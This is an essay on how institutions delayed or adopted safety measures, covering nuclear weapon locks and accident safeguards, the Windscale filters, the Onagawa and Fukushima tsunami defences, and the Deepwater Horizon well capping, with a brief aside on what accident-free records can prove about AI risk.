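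Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico developed both the locks and the safety switches. Stevens (2001) explains why Sandia kept them separate in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Commanders want to release a lock soon after they receive a valid order, so that the weapon is ready, but the safety switches should hold until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

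### Locks for the weapons in Europe

In early 1960, the United States began to deploy nuclear weapons more widely in Europe and assigned some to allied units, although Americans were supposed to keep custody. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites that December and strongly criticised the custody arrangements. Their scientific adviser, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had recently heard Sandia engineers describe a coded switch for preventing accidents. Agnew realised the switch could also stop people from using a weapon without permission.

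According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

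Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a psychotic individual and would deter troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis. The locks couldn't guarantee that a stolen weapon would be useless, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with. Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, which Wiesner expected to cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority in March 1963.

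Stevens reports that the first kits were available to Air Force units only about seven months after the funding became available. Sandia already had a switch to adapt, and the president wanted the work done.

Many officers did not want the locks. Some of those who studied the question in 1961 believed that guards and procedures were enough. The engineers had called the device a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive". Stevens also describes extreme resentment among some military personnel, who felt that civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them. The batteries in early models did sometimes run down and leave the weapon locked.

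To reassure people who worried about readiness, Wiesner noted that commanders could give the lock's number to the American custodian stationed with the weapon, which would then be as ready for use as before. Allied troops still couldn't use it by themselves, but the lock would not stop the custodian.

### The Minuteman code

Weapons outside Europe got locks later. In August 1963, officials put off deciding on locks for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report, according to a summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The Minuteman force grew to 1,000 missiles during the 1960s.

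Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of that decade, believed that he had personally made sure the missiles had locks. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the missiles did have locks, but that everyone knew the combination was eight zeros. According to him, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles and long-range bombers, had chosen it so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. His crew's checklist included making sure that every digit was still set to zero. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him about the combination.

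The Air Force denied the claim, telling Congress that crews had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel that unlocked the missiles, and Blair found no step in the launch checklist for entering another number. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a project to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. New panels would work only with a code sent with the launch order.

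The manual supports Blair, though one could argue that a row of zeros was a blank setting and not a code. The 1977 history makes this question much less important, because the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever the digits were, so the installed lock was no obstacle to them. They still had to follow a rule that two people be present to watch each other, but Blair says crews routinely broke it by sleeping on duty.

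The Strategic Air Command changed the panels to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, so it decided to let one crew member sleep while the other kept watch. It then needed a technical barrier to replace the second watcher. Blair had been asking for working codes since leaving the Air Force in 1974 because he was worried about terrorists, and his requests may have helped. But the official history he quotes links the change to letting a crew member sleep.

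For shipboard weapons other than submarine missiles, the Navy had long relied on a different system, a removable part that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. Stevens writes that this would have reduced the readiness of submarine missiles too much. In 1990 submarine crews still needed an order from outside to launch, but they could physically launch without a code from outside.

### Three accidents and a numerical standard

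Sandia began adding protection against accidents before it added the locks. From 1959 to 1961 it fitted weapons going to Europe with switches that sense the motion of flight, so that a handling mistake on the ground couldn't arm them. Its engineers called these switches "goofproofers", and Stevens heard that the Air Force told a Sandia manager bluntly that it had no "goof off" personnel.

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The National Security Archive (2022) published Sandia's reports on the crash. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the arming steps on its way down. It didn't explode because one switch was still set to "safe". The same type of switch had failed in other incidents, according to a separate Archive publication.

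Two later accidents scattered plutonium. In 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off when they hit the ground. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs went off. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on continuous alert that year.

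In March and April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department committee that worked with the civilian makers of the weapons, set three limits:

- In normal storage and use, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, the chance must be no more than one in a million.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

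Earlier requirements were often written as "one in a million" without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could have had a total risk of about one in 100. A requirement of one in a billion per weapon lowers that total to about one in 100,000.

Sandia set up its first nuclear safety department the same year, under Stevens. Its engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how the parts would behave. They found, for example, that a charred circuit board can conduct electricity where the designer relied on it to insulate.

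By 1972 they had the strong-link/weak-link design. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) explains how it meets Walske's limit for accidents. Tests gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. With two of them, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This is correct only if the links fail independently, so the designers made one respond to a code from the operator and the other to the weapon's motion in flight. The weak link protects against extreme heat, which might destroy both of the other links.

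The first bomb with this design entered the stockpile in 1977, nine years after Walske's letters. The first weapon with an "insensitive" explosive followed in 1979. This explosive is much harder to set off in a crash, so a crash is less likely to scatter plutonium.

### Peurifoy's campaign

At first only new weapons got the strong-link/weak-link design, and many older ones remained in service without it. PBS's *The Accident Report* describes Bob Peurifoy as Sandia's leading advocate for nuclear weapon safety. He became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. Within months he had concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk, and he proposed a retrofit.

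Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal on February 1, 1974, and rejected it. According to Stevens, they argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would do more good in research. The replacement argument was the best, because refitting a bomb that is about to be retired is a poor use of money, but some of the weapons stayed in use for another 16 years.

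Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, then put the warning in writing. In a letter of November 15, 1974, he recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and, until then, keep them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

Donald Cotter, who received the warning at the Defense Department, had been a Sandia engineer in the early 1960s and had carried the first locks to Washington to show officials. Sandia now showed him weapon parts that fires and crashes had damaged. Stevens writes that Cotter and Ernest Graves, the general in charge of weapons at the civilian agency that made them, reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason".

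The government responded by ordering more studies. Stevens calls the response mostly delay, though he praises the technical quality of the study that followed. Peurifoy's group kept giving its presentation, which about 2,200 people had seen by 1985 and about 5,000 by 1990.

Progress was much faster on new weapons, which needed Peurifoy's approval before they could enter the stockpile. He refused to approve any without the new safety features. He had no such power over weapons the armed services already held. Refits of those older weapons began only in 1984, and the programme for the Mark 28, an old bomb near the top of Sandia's list of concerns, ran out of money a year later.

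The short-range attack missile, or SRAM-A, was the most worrying weapon still on alert. Bombers carried it while they waited on the runway, where it was exposed to engine fires and crashes by other aircraft. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

The missile stayed on alert for almost ten more years, until Senator John Glenn took an interest and *The Washington Post* reported the problem. At a Senate hearing in May 1990, Energy Department officials said all the weapons were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories gave evidence that undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers, and by the end of the year he had made the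 removal permanent in peacetime.

That December a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee. At the start of 1990, 18 years after Sandia developed the strong-link/weak-link design, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had it, and only 25% had the insensitive explosive. The panel found no technical reason to delay putting the strong-link/weak-link design in every weapon and the insensitive explosive in every bomb and missile that aircraft carried.

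By the mid-1990s, soon after the Cold War ended, most of the panel's concerns had gone away, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* describes all the weapons that the United States planned to keep under the START II treaty as fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. The managers who had expected retirement to solve the problem were right in the end, but in 1974 they could not have known when the Cold War would end.

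### Why it took so long

The armed services wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never work otherwise. But a safety feature that fails can stop a weapon from working. In the 1960s, a safety mechanism in a submarine missile's warhead had so many faults that the Navy lost almost all confidence in the warhead and eventually had to replace every one.

Some features also reduced performance even when they worked. The insensitive explosive has about two thirds of the energy of the ordinary kind, so a warhead needs more of it. The Drell panel calculated that using it in the Trident II submarine missile would have meant giving up either one of eight warheads, about 10% of the missile's range, or a modest part of each warhead's power. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive. They thought the insensitive kind would add very little safety, because the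 Navy handled its missiles in isolated places.

Retrofits also competed with new weapons for money. In 1979 the Defense Department agreed to some retrofits on condition that they didn't interfere with buying new weapons. One estimate put the cost of refitting the Air Force's two most widely used bombs at $360 million, much more than the locks in Europe had cost, and no top officials were asking for the work.

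Secrecy made it easier to leave the weapons as they were. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, concludes that officials concealed the risks so well that even presidents and defense secretaries often didn't know about them. Peurifoy himself was unaware of many accidents until his promotion gave him access to the reports. Engineers who believe the existing devices have always worked have little reason to design better ones.

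### The argument that nothing ever exploded

Defenders of the older weapons could point out that none had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the physicist Ray Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect" after 45 years.

How much this shows depends on how many serious accidents there were. When Stevens took over the safety department, the records included 23 weapons that had been directly exposed to fire in accidents, and none had detonated. Suppose that each had the same independent chance, p, of detonating. The highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with 23 escapes, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

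(1 − p)²³ = 0.05,

so p is about 12%. The true figure was probably far lower, because engineers also had tests and design studies to go on. But the record alone couldn't show that the weapons met Walske's limit of one in a million, which would have taken about three million fires without a detonation. By 1990, better computer models had also shown that the risk was greater than experts had believed for some warheads.

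The stronger argument against the retrofits is that a change in procedure had already removed much of the danger. The accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule all involved bombers flying with nuclear weapons. The Drell panel found that no accident with an American weapon scattered plutonium after the airborne alert ended in 1968. Ending the flights required no new hardware and took effect at once. But it did not protect bombers waiting on runways, such as those at Grand Forks, where safety depended on the wind.

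The panel wanted anyone who said a weapon was safe to prove it, and did not accept a lack of evidence of danger as proof. AI companies have an even shorter record to rely on. By the same calculation, three years of internal use without a catastrophe could not, on their own, rule out a 60% annual risk of one.

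## Filters and sea defences at nuclear power plants

The British scientists who built the country's first large reactors fitted a safety feature in case of a serious accident, although they had no earlier one to learn from. Two Japanese power companies later built nuclear plants on the same coast, with similar estimates of the danger from the sea. When a large tsunami hit, only one of the plants melted down.

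### Cockcroft's filters at Windscale

The two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, began making plutonium for British bombs in 1950 and 1951. Air cooled each core and left through a tall chimney, so in a fire it would carry radioactive material across the countryside.

Terence Price, a physicist at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what such a fire would do. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the objection that the two tons of air going up the chimney every second were too much to filter. Price's worry nonetheless reached Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, who came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the reactors needed filters. By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top instead of in the base. The office of Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the reactors, called the filters "Cockcroft's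 follies".

In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire. Water failed to put it out, and the flames died down only after the operators turned off the cooling fans. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) concludes that the accident would have been far worse without the filters.

It is hard to say how much worse the accident would have been without the filters. Popular accounts often say that they caught about 95% of the radioactive dust. That figure can't apply to the whole release, because the filters let gases through and much of the iodine escaped as vapour.

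Scientists have better evidence of what escaped, partly because air samplers across Europe picked up iodine, caesium and polonium from the fire. In 2007 John Garland and Richard Wakeford estimated that the fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 180 of caesium-137, though the true amounts could be half or double that. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that this was about twice as much radioactive material as people had thought. EBSCO reports that the estimate of the cancers the release would eventually cause rose from 200 to 240.

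The benefit of the filters depends heavily on what share of the caesium they caught, which is uncertain. If they caught half, 360 terabecquerels would have escaped without them, compared with 3,600 if they caught 95%.

### One tsunami, two plants

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the coast of north-eastern Japan, where there were five nuclear plants. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than any of the others, including Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi.

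| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Ground level | 14.8 m, or 13.8 m after the earthquake | 10 m at reactors 1 to 4 |
| Wave the designers planned for | About 3 m at first, later 9.1 m and then 13.6 m | About 3 m at first, 5.5 m by early 2008 |
| Wave in 2011 | About 13 m | About 13 m, with water reaching about 15 m on the site |
| Outcome | Safe shutdown | Three meltdowns |

Both companies started with an estimate of about 3 metres. The main difference was that Tohoku Electric put its plant almost 5 metres higher.

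At Fukushima the water knocked out the power supply and the cooling system, and 80,000 people had to leave their homes, Eco-Business reports. The gym at the Onagawa plant sheltered people for three months after they lost their homes. But the earthquake lowered the land at Onagawa by about a metre, leaving it only about 0.8 metres above the wave, according to *Is it safe to restart disaster-hit Onagawa Nuclear Power Station?* from CNIC, a group critical of nuclear power. Some water still got into a basement through an opening and disabled part of one reactor's cooling equipment. Onagawa kept one of its five outside power lines, while Fukushima Daiichi lost all of its own.

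### Did one engineer save Onagawa?

Many accounts credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of Tohoku Electric. *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, which summarises a Japanese newspaper profile, says he was apparently the only person on the project to push for 14.8 metres. His colleagues thought 12 metres would be enough and called his proposal excessive.

Ground at 12 metres would have sunk to 11 metres in the earthquake, and the wave would have put it under about 2 metres of water.

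The story is probably too simple. It describes a breakwater, but 14.8 metres was the height of the ground. Tohoku Electric had also compared possible site levels and judged that about 15 metres was the most suitable before it asked outside experts about tsunamis. It then set up a committee of nine specialists, which began work in July 1968. They warned that an earthquake farther south, like the one in 869, could produce a wave higher than the 3 metres the company had estimated. Hirai may well have argued hardest for the extra height, but the company's own comparison and the experts' doubts supported him.

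### Tokyo Electric's 15.7 metres

In July 2002 a Japanese government earthquake research body judged that the kind of earthquake that causes unusually large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. From 2006 power companies had to recheck their older plants against new earthquake guidelines, so Tokyo Electric's civil engineers had to decide whether to use this forecast.

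A Tokyo High Court judgment gives the most detailed account of what happened next. At a meeting on February 16, 2008, the company's president and other top executives received slides that raised the tsunami height used for planning from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7 metres. The slides proposed waterproof pump motors and better door seals. Nobody at the meeting asked about the tsunami. A manager later told prosecutors that the executives had accepted the plan, but the court found that they had only heard a brief introduction to it.

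A subsidiary then did a fuller calculation, moving a model of the earthquake behind the 1896 tsunami to the position that would be worst for the plant. The water rose highest on the south side of the site, reaching 15.707 metres. That would flood the ground where the first four reactors stood to a depth of up to 5.7 metres.

On June 10 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. The figure surprised everyone. A wall alone would have to rise about 10 metres above the existing ground to keep the water out. With an offshore breakwater, a wall of about 3 metres might be enough.

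The engineers argued mainly that the experts who would review the plant's safety for the regulator wanted companies to use the forecast. They admitted that the forecast gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but said it couldn't be ruled out scientifically. Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment.

In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 15.7-metre estimate. Tokyo Electric meant to act on the result, so Muto had postponed a wall without rejecting it. But in the meantime the company built nothing to keep a wave of that height out of the buildings. The society was still working when the tsunami came, only four days after Tokyo Electric had given the regulator the estimate.

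Tokyo Electric's executives saw a quantified warning and ordered more research instead of the safety measures that Muehlhauser's argument for hope would lead one to expect.

### Was the forecast good enough to act on?

At his trial, Ichiro Takekuro, Muto's superior, said, "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure," according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. The forecast was uncertain because it rested on three earthquakes in about 400 years, and experts disagreed about where one of them had started. The body that made the forecast gave it a C for both location and probability, on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster-prevention office would have preferred not to publish it, and had a warning about its limits added to the preface.

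But many specialists took the idea seriously. In a 2004 survey, seismologists on average gave 60% weight to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima.

Tokyo Electric also had estimates of how rare a dangerous wave would be. One from 2004 put the yearly chance of a 10-metre wave at reactor 4 slightly below one in 100,000. A court later put the company's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of

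13.3 trillion × 1/100,000 = 133 million yen a year,

which would be a poor reason to build a huge wall. If the chance was really one in 1,000, the expected loss was 13.3 billion yen a year, and strong protection would have been much easier to justify. The method behind the estimate was unfinished, so a careful company could not have relied on the lower figure.

The other defence is that critics are judging with hindsight. Large companies receive many alarming forecasts, and after a disaster people remember the one that came true. One way to allow for this is to look at what other companies did with the same forecast before 2011. The engineers told Muto that Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai plant farther south, was basing its plans on the forecast. Tohoku Electric, whose plant survived, was among the more doubtful companies in 2008. It thought companies need not treat the forecast as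 settled, and was going to ask experts about that view.

Japan Atomic Power raised the wall around Tokai's seawater pumps, partly because of a separate estimate by the local government. The 2011 wave at Tokai was about 5.4 metres high and would have gone over the old wall. One of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators flooded because workers hadn't finished sealing the wall, but the other two kept running. Tokai is good evidence that a company could reasonably have acted before 2011, though it faced a much smaller wave than Fukushima Daiichi and needed a much smaller wall.

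A wall at Fukushima might also have failed. The real earthquake was far stronger than the one in the calculation, and the water came over a wider stretch of the shore. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court ruled that nobody had shown that an order from the regulator would have prevented the accident, whether or not the regulator could have foreseen it (Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*). These doubts apply more to a wall designed for one particular wave than to sealed doors or spare batteries on high ground, which could help whichever direction the water came from.

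Synolakis and Kânoğlu conclude in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that people had grossly underestimated how large an earthquake the region's defences should allow for. A better study of the danger might have justified stronger protection long before 2008, which makes the accident look less like bad luck.

### What the inquiry and the courts decided

In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and wrote that it could and should have been foreseen and prevented. The commission found that the company and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that each had let the other put off work to prevent this.

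Court-appointed lawyers took up the criminal case against the executives after prosecutors had twice declined to bring it. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, in 2019, and an appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. On March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court of Japan made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. According to Newsday, the court considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable.

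Shareholders were more successful at first, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives in July 2022 to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found the 2002 forecast scientifically reliable and called Muto's delay "unforgivable".

That court ruled that a fifth executive did not have to pay, because measures ordered around July 2010, when he failed to act, might not have been ready by the tsunami eight months later. It found that the other four could probably have prevented the accident by ordering measures in time. Muto, for example, had 32 months between the decision to ask for more study and the tsunami.

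On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the court ruled the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami clearly enough to have a legal duty to act. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that the shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said the ruling would mean nobody could ever be liable, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes. The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court.

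Kawai's objection is overstated, since a better-supported forecast might have satisfied the court. But the ruling weakens executives' incentive to act on a doubtful forecast. The ruling doesn't settle whether acting would have been wise, because a precaution can be worth its cost long before the law requires it.

Fukushima evacuees have won compensation from Tokyo Electric but not from the state. The Supreme Court ruled 3–1 in June 2022 that the state was not liable, JAIF reports, and lower courts have largely followed that ruling. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered the company to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs, who had sought 2.9 billion. 张 (2026) adds in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* that more than 20,000 people still cannot return home.

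### Authority, cost and the regulator

Cockcroft ran a national laboratory, and Hirai had been a vice-president. Tokyo Electric's civil engineers had a better calculation than either of them, but they needed Muto's permission to act on it. Muto was also a senior engineer, so seniority helps only when the person who has it is worried. People also remember Cockcroft and Hirai because the disasters came, and have probably forgotten other engineers who insisted on expensive protection that was never needed.

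Cost explains more. Tohoku Electric chose its ground level before it built anything, when adding a few metres changed the earthworks but not the reactors. Cockcroft's filters were harder to add because the chimneys were already going up. Tokyo Electric would have had to retrofit a working plant, and its engineers said they could not finish before their safety report was due in June 2009. Admitting the danger might also have led to a shutdown, and the company's two Fukushima plants produced enough electricity to meet about 23% of its region's demand.

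However, the cost of a wall doesn't excuse the lack of smaller measures. The February slides had already proposed waterproof motors and stronger seals. A company that can't quickly afford full protection can still buy partial protection while it studies the rest.

Onagawa and Fukushima had the same regulator, so the regulator can't be the reason Onagawa did better. But it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government's 2010 energy plan called for at least 14 new reactors by 2030, which helps explain why Tokyo Electric could wait. Tokyo Electric's engineers expected the reviewers to demand protection against the larger wave, but by March 2011 the company still hadn't submitted its final report on Fukushima.

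Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012. CNIC reports that the regulator spent nearly six years and 176 meetings reviewing the second reactor at Onagawa. The plant now has to withstand a 23.1-metre wave, and the top of its new sea wall is 29 metres above sea level.

The regulator's independence hasn't made companies honest. In September 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric said they would resign because the company had spent years manipulating earthquake data for two reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). FACTA's *ソフトバンクが本命／東電にKKRら外部資本導入で崩れ去る「九電力体制」* (2026) reports that the company had ignored repeated warnings from insiders. The regulator began investigating in February 2025, after a tip from outside the company.

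## Sealing the Deepwater Horizon oil well

Tokyo Electric needed its protection in place before the tsunami arrived. A blown-out oil well can leak for months, so its owner may still have time to build a missing safety feature during the emergency. BP had to try to do so in 2010, with more money and expert help than most companies would have.

On the evening of April 20, gas from BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) lists 11 people killed and 17 injured. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from its broken pipe 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) below the surface.

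A 53-foot stack of valves and cutting blades, called a blowout preventer, stood on top of the well. Only one part, the blind shear ram, could cut through the drill pipe and close the well completely, and it failed. The only other proven remedy was a relief well, which engineers drill to meet the leaking well deep underground and plug the leaking well with cement. BP expected to need about 100 days to drill one.

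### The attempts in order

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate the spill. Its staff interviewed many of the people involved for the National Oil Spill Commission's *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper from November 2010. These were BP's main attempts, apart from the relief wells:

| Attempt | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the blowout preventer with underwater robots | April 21 – May 5 | The ram closed only partly |
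| Lowering a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak | May 6–8 | Icy crystals of gas and water clogged the dome |
| Pushing a tube into the broken pipe | May 16–25 | Collected about 22,000 barrels, but most of the oil escaped |
| "Top kill": pumping in heavy mud, then bits of rubber and golf balls | May 26–28 | The flow was probably too strong |
| Loose-fitting cap, or "top hat" | June 3 – July 10 | Collected up to about 15,000 barrels a day |
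| Capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer fixed on top of the old one | July 10–15 | Closed the well |

Transocean, which owned the rig, had changed the blowout preventer's plumbing without properly recording the change. As a result, engineers trying to close one of the rams spent nearly ten days sending pressure to a different one that couldn't stop the oil. Meanwhile, oil and sand were wearing down the parts the engineers hoped to close.

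BP already had several steel domes from shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and it adapted one in about ten days. It knew about the crystals and planned to melt them with warm water once the dome was in place. But they formed while the crew was lowering the dome, and made it so buoyant that it began to float up towards the ships. BP had told the government that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High", while experts elsewhere in the industry expected it to fail. BP learned from this and injected methanol into the top hat to keep crystals from forming.

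Whether the top kill would work depended on how fast the oil was flowing, which nobody knew. BP's head of engineering recalled that it was unlikely to work above 15,000 barrels a day, and the official estimate at the time was 5,000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) gives BP's later estimate for mid-May as 24,900 to 34,900 barrels a day, and the government's for late May as about 60,000. At either rate, mud alone was unlikely to work. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021) also attributes the failure to too little pressure from the mud.

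BP thought instead that pressure-relief disks in one of the well's steel linings had collapsed and let the mud escape into the rock. If so, closing the top of the well could force oil out through the same holes and up through the seabed, where it would be almost impossible to contain. BP and the government therefore gave up the idea of putting a second blowout preventer on the first and concentrated on collecting the oil, which delayed the eventual solution.

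### The decision to keep the well closed

BP's engineers discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout. They finished building and testing the capping stack on June 30, but didn't close it until July 15. In between, they straightened the connection on the old blowout preventer and installed the stack, an operation they had rehearsed on land.

Government scientists calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before any oil broke through the seabed. They set a limit of 20,000 and agreed beforehand how to respond to the pressure in the closed well:

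- Below 6,000 pounds per square inch (psi), serious damage was likely, and BP would have to reopen the well within six hours.
- Between 6,000 and 7,500 psi, the test could run for 24 hours.
- Above 7,500 psi, a leak was unlikely, and the test could run for 48 hours.

The first readings were just over 6,600 psi. The government's science advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and wanted to reopen the well. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, reminded officials that the agreed rules allowed 24 hours at that pressure. Overnight, a government scientist in California, Paul Hsieh, built a model of the reservoir from a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure chart. The model showed that the reservoir had probably just lost more pressure than expected. The well stayed shut. It had been closed 87 days after the blowout by the Commission's count and 86 by the court's.

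Rules that people had agreed on only days earlier kept them from undoing the repair. BP filled the well with mud and cement in early August, and officials declared it dead on September 19, after the relief well had reached it.

### How much oil escaped

No meter measured the flow of oil, so experts estimated the total from pressure readings and rock samples. At a trial in 2013, the US government argued for 5.0 million barrels and BP for 3.26 million. BP's maximum fine depended on the total. The court decided on 4.0 million. BP had captured 810,000 barrels before they reached the sea, so 3.19 million entered the Gulf.

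BP's expert Martin Blunt used the formula

oil released = N × c × Δp,

where N is the amount of oil connected to the well, c is the compressibility of the rock and fluids, and Δp is the fall in pressure. More compressible rock squeezes out more oil as the pressure falls. Blunt put the rock's compressibility at 6.35 millionths per psi, based on laboratory tests. The government used 12, a figure BP itself had called the most likely during the spill. It objected that nearly half of the rock samples had been too fragile to test, so the results came from the strongest rock.

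This disagreement may explain about half of the gap. Blunt's other figures were 112 million barrels and 1,367 psi, so his total implies that c was about 21.3 millionths. If everything above 6.35 came from the fluids, using the government's figure for the rock raises c to about 26.9 millionths, and

112 million × 0.0000269 × 1,367 ≈ 4.1 million barrels.

The two sides also disagreed about how the flow had changed. BP argued that it started slowly and grew as the oil wore away obstructions over at least 35 days. The government thought the obstructions had mattered for only a few days, after which the flow gradually fell as the reservoir emptied.

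BP had also lied about the flow rate. It pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by defending the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day when its own documents contained much higher ones. The court found no proof that the lie delayed the cap, because officials had never trusted the number. The Commission's staff thought low estimates hindered planning for the dome and the top kill. Both views could be right, since officials who distrusted BP's number still had no good one of their own.

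### What BP could have had ready

BP's spill response plan ran to more than 500 pages, but it gave only three instructions for stopping a deepwater blowout: try to close the blowout preventer with robots, drill a relief well and assemble a team of experts. Yet Tony Hayward, who headed BP at the time, testified that the company had identified such a blowout as one of its highest risks.

BP could also have had a capping stack ready. Its lawyer acknowledged at trial that some type of capping device had been "feasible and practical". But no regulation required one, and oil companies didn't normally keep one on hand. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana therefore refused to award punitive damages for BP's poor preparation.

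The plaintiffs claimed that BP could have closed the well within 24 days if it had owned a stack. At the average rate implied by the court's total, that would have kept about 2.9 million barrels in the ground. The court agreed that a stack would have saved time, but it didn't endorse the 24-day estimate. That estimate looks optimistic, because BP would still have had to find out whether it could safely close the well. The old blowout preventer had one pressure sensor, accurate only to within 400 psi, whereas the sensors on the new stack were accurate to within 2 psi. A contractor told the Commission's staff that companies designing a well didn't normally consider what would happen if they lost control of it.

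The industry also had a warning 31 years earlier, in June 1979, when Ixtoc I, a well belonging to Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, blew out in the Bay of Campeche. It released about 3 million barrels of oil before Pemex sealed it in March 1980. Pemex pumped in mud and then metal balls, lowered a steel cone nicknamed the "Sombrero" over the leak, and drilled relief wells. BP's dome, top kill and golf balls were versions of the same methods, used in water 30 times as deep. BP stopped its leak in less than a third of the time because it then built a capping stack.

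Between the two spills, companies invested heavily in reaching deeper oil. In June 2010 Representative Edward Markey told executives of the five largest oil companies that they had spent $39 billion on exploration in three years, but an average of $20 million a year on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response. A Coast Guard review, excerpted in LSU Law's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, found that public and private investment in preparing for spills had fallen over the previous decade. ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms says commission* quotes the Commission's finding that the regulator's budget had shrunk or barely changed over 20 years while deepwater drilling expanded dramatically.

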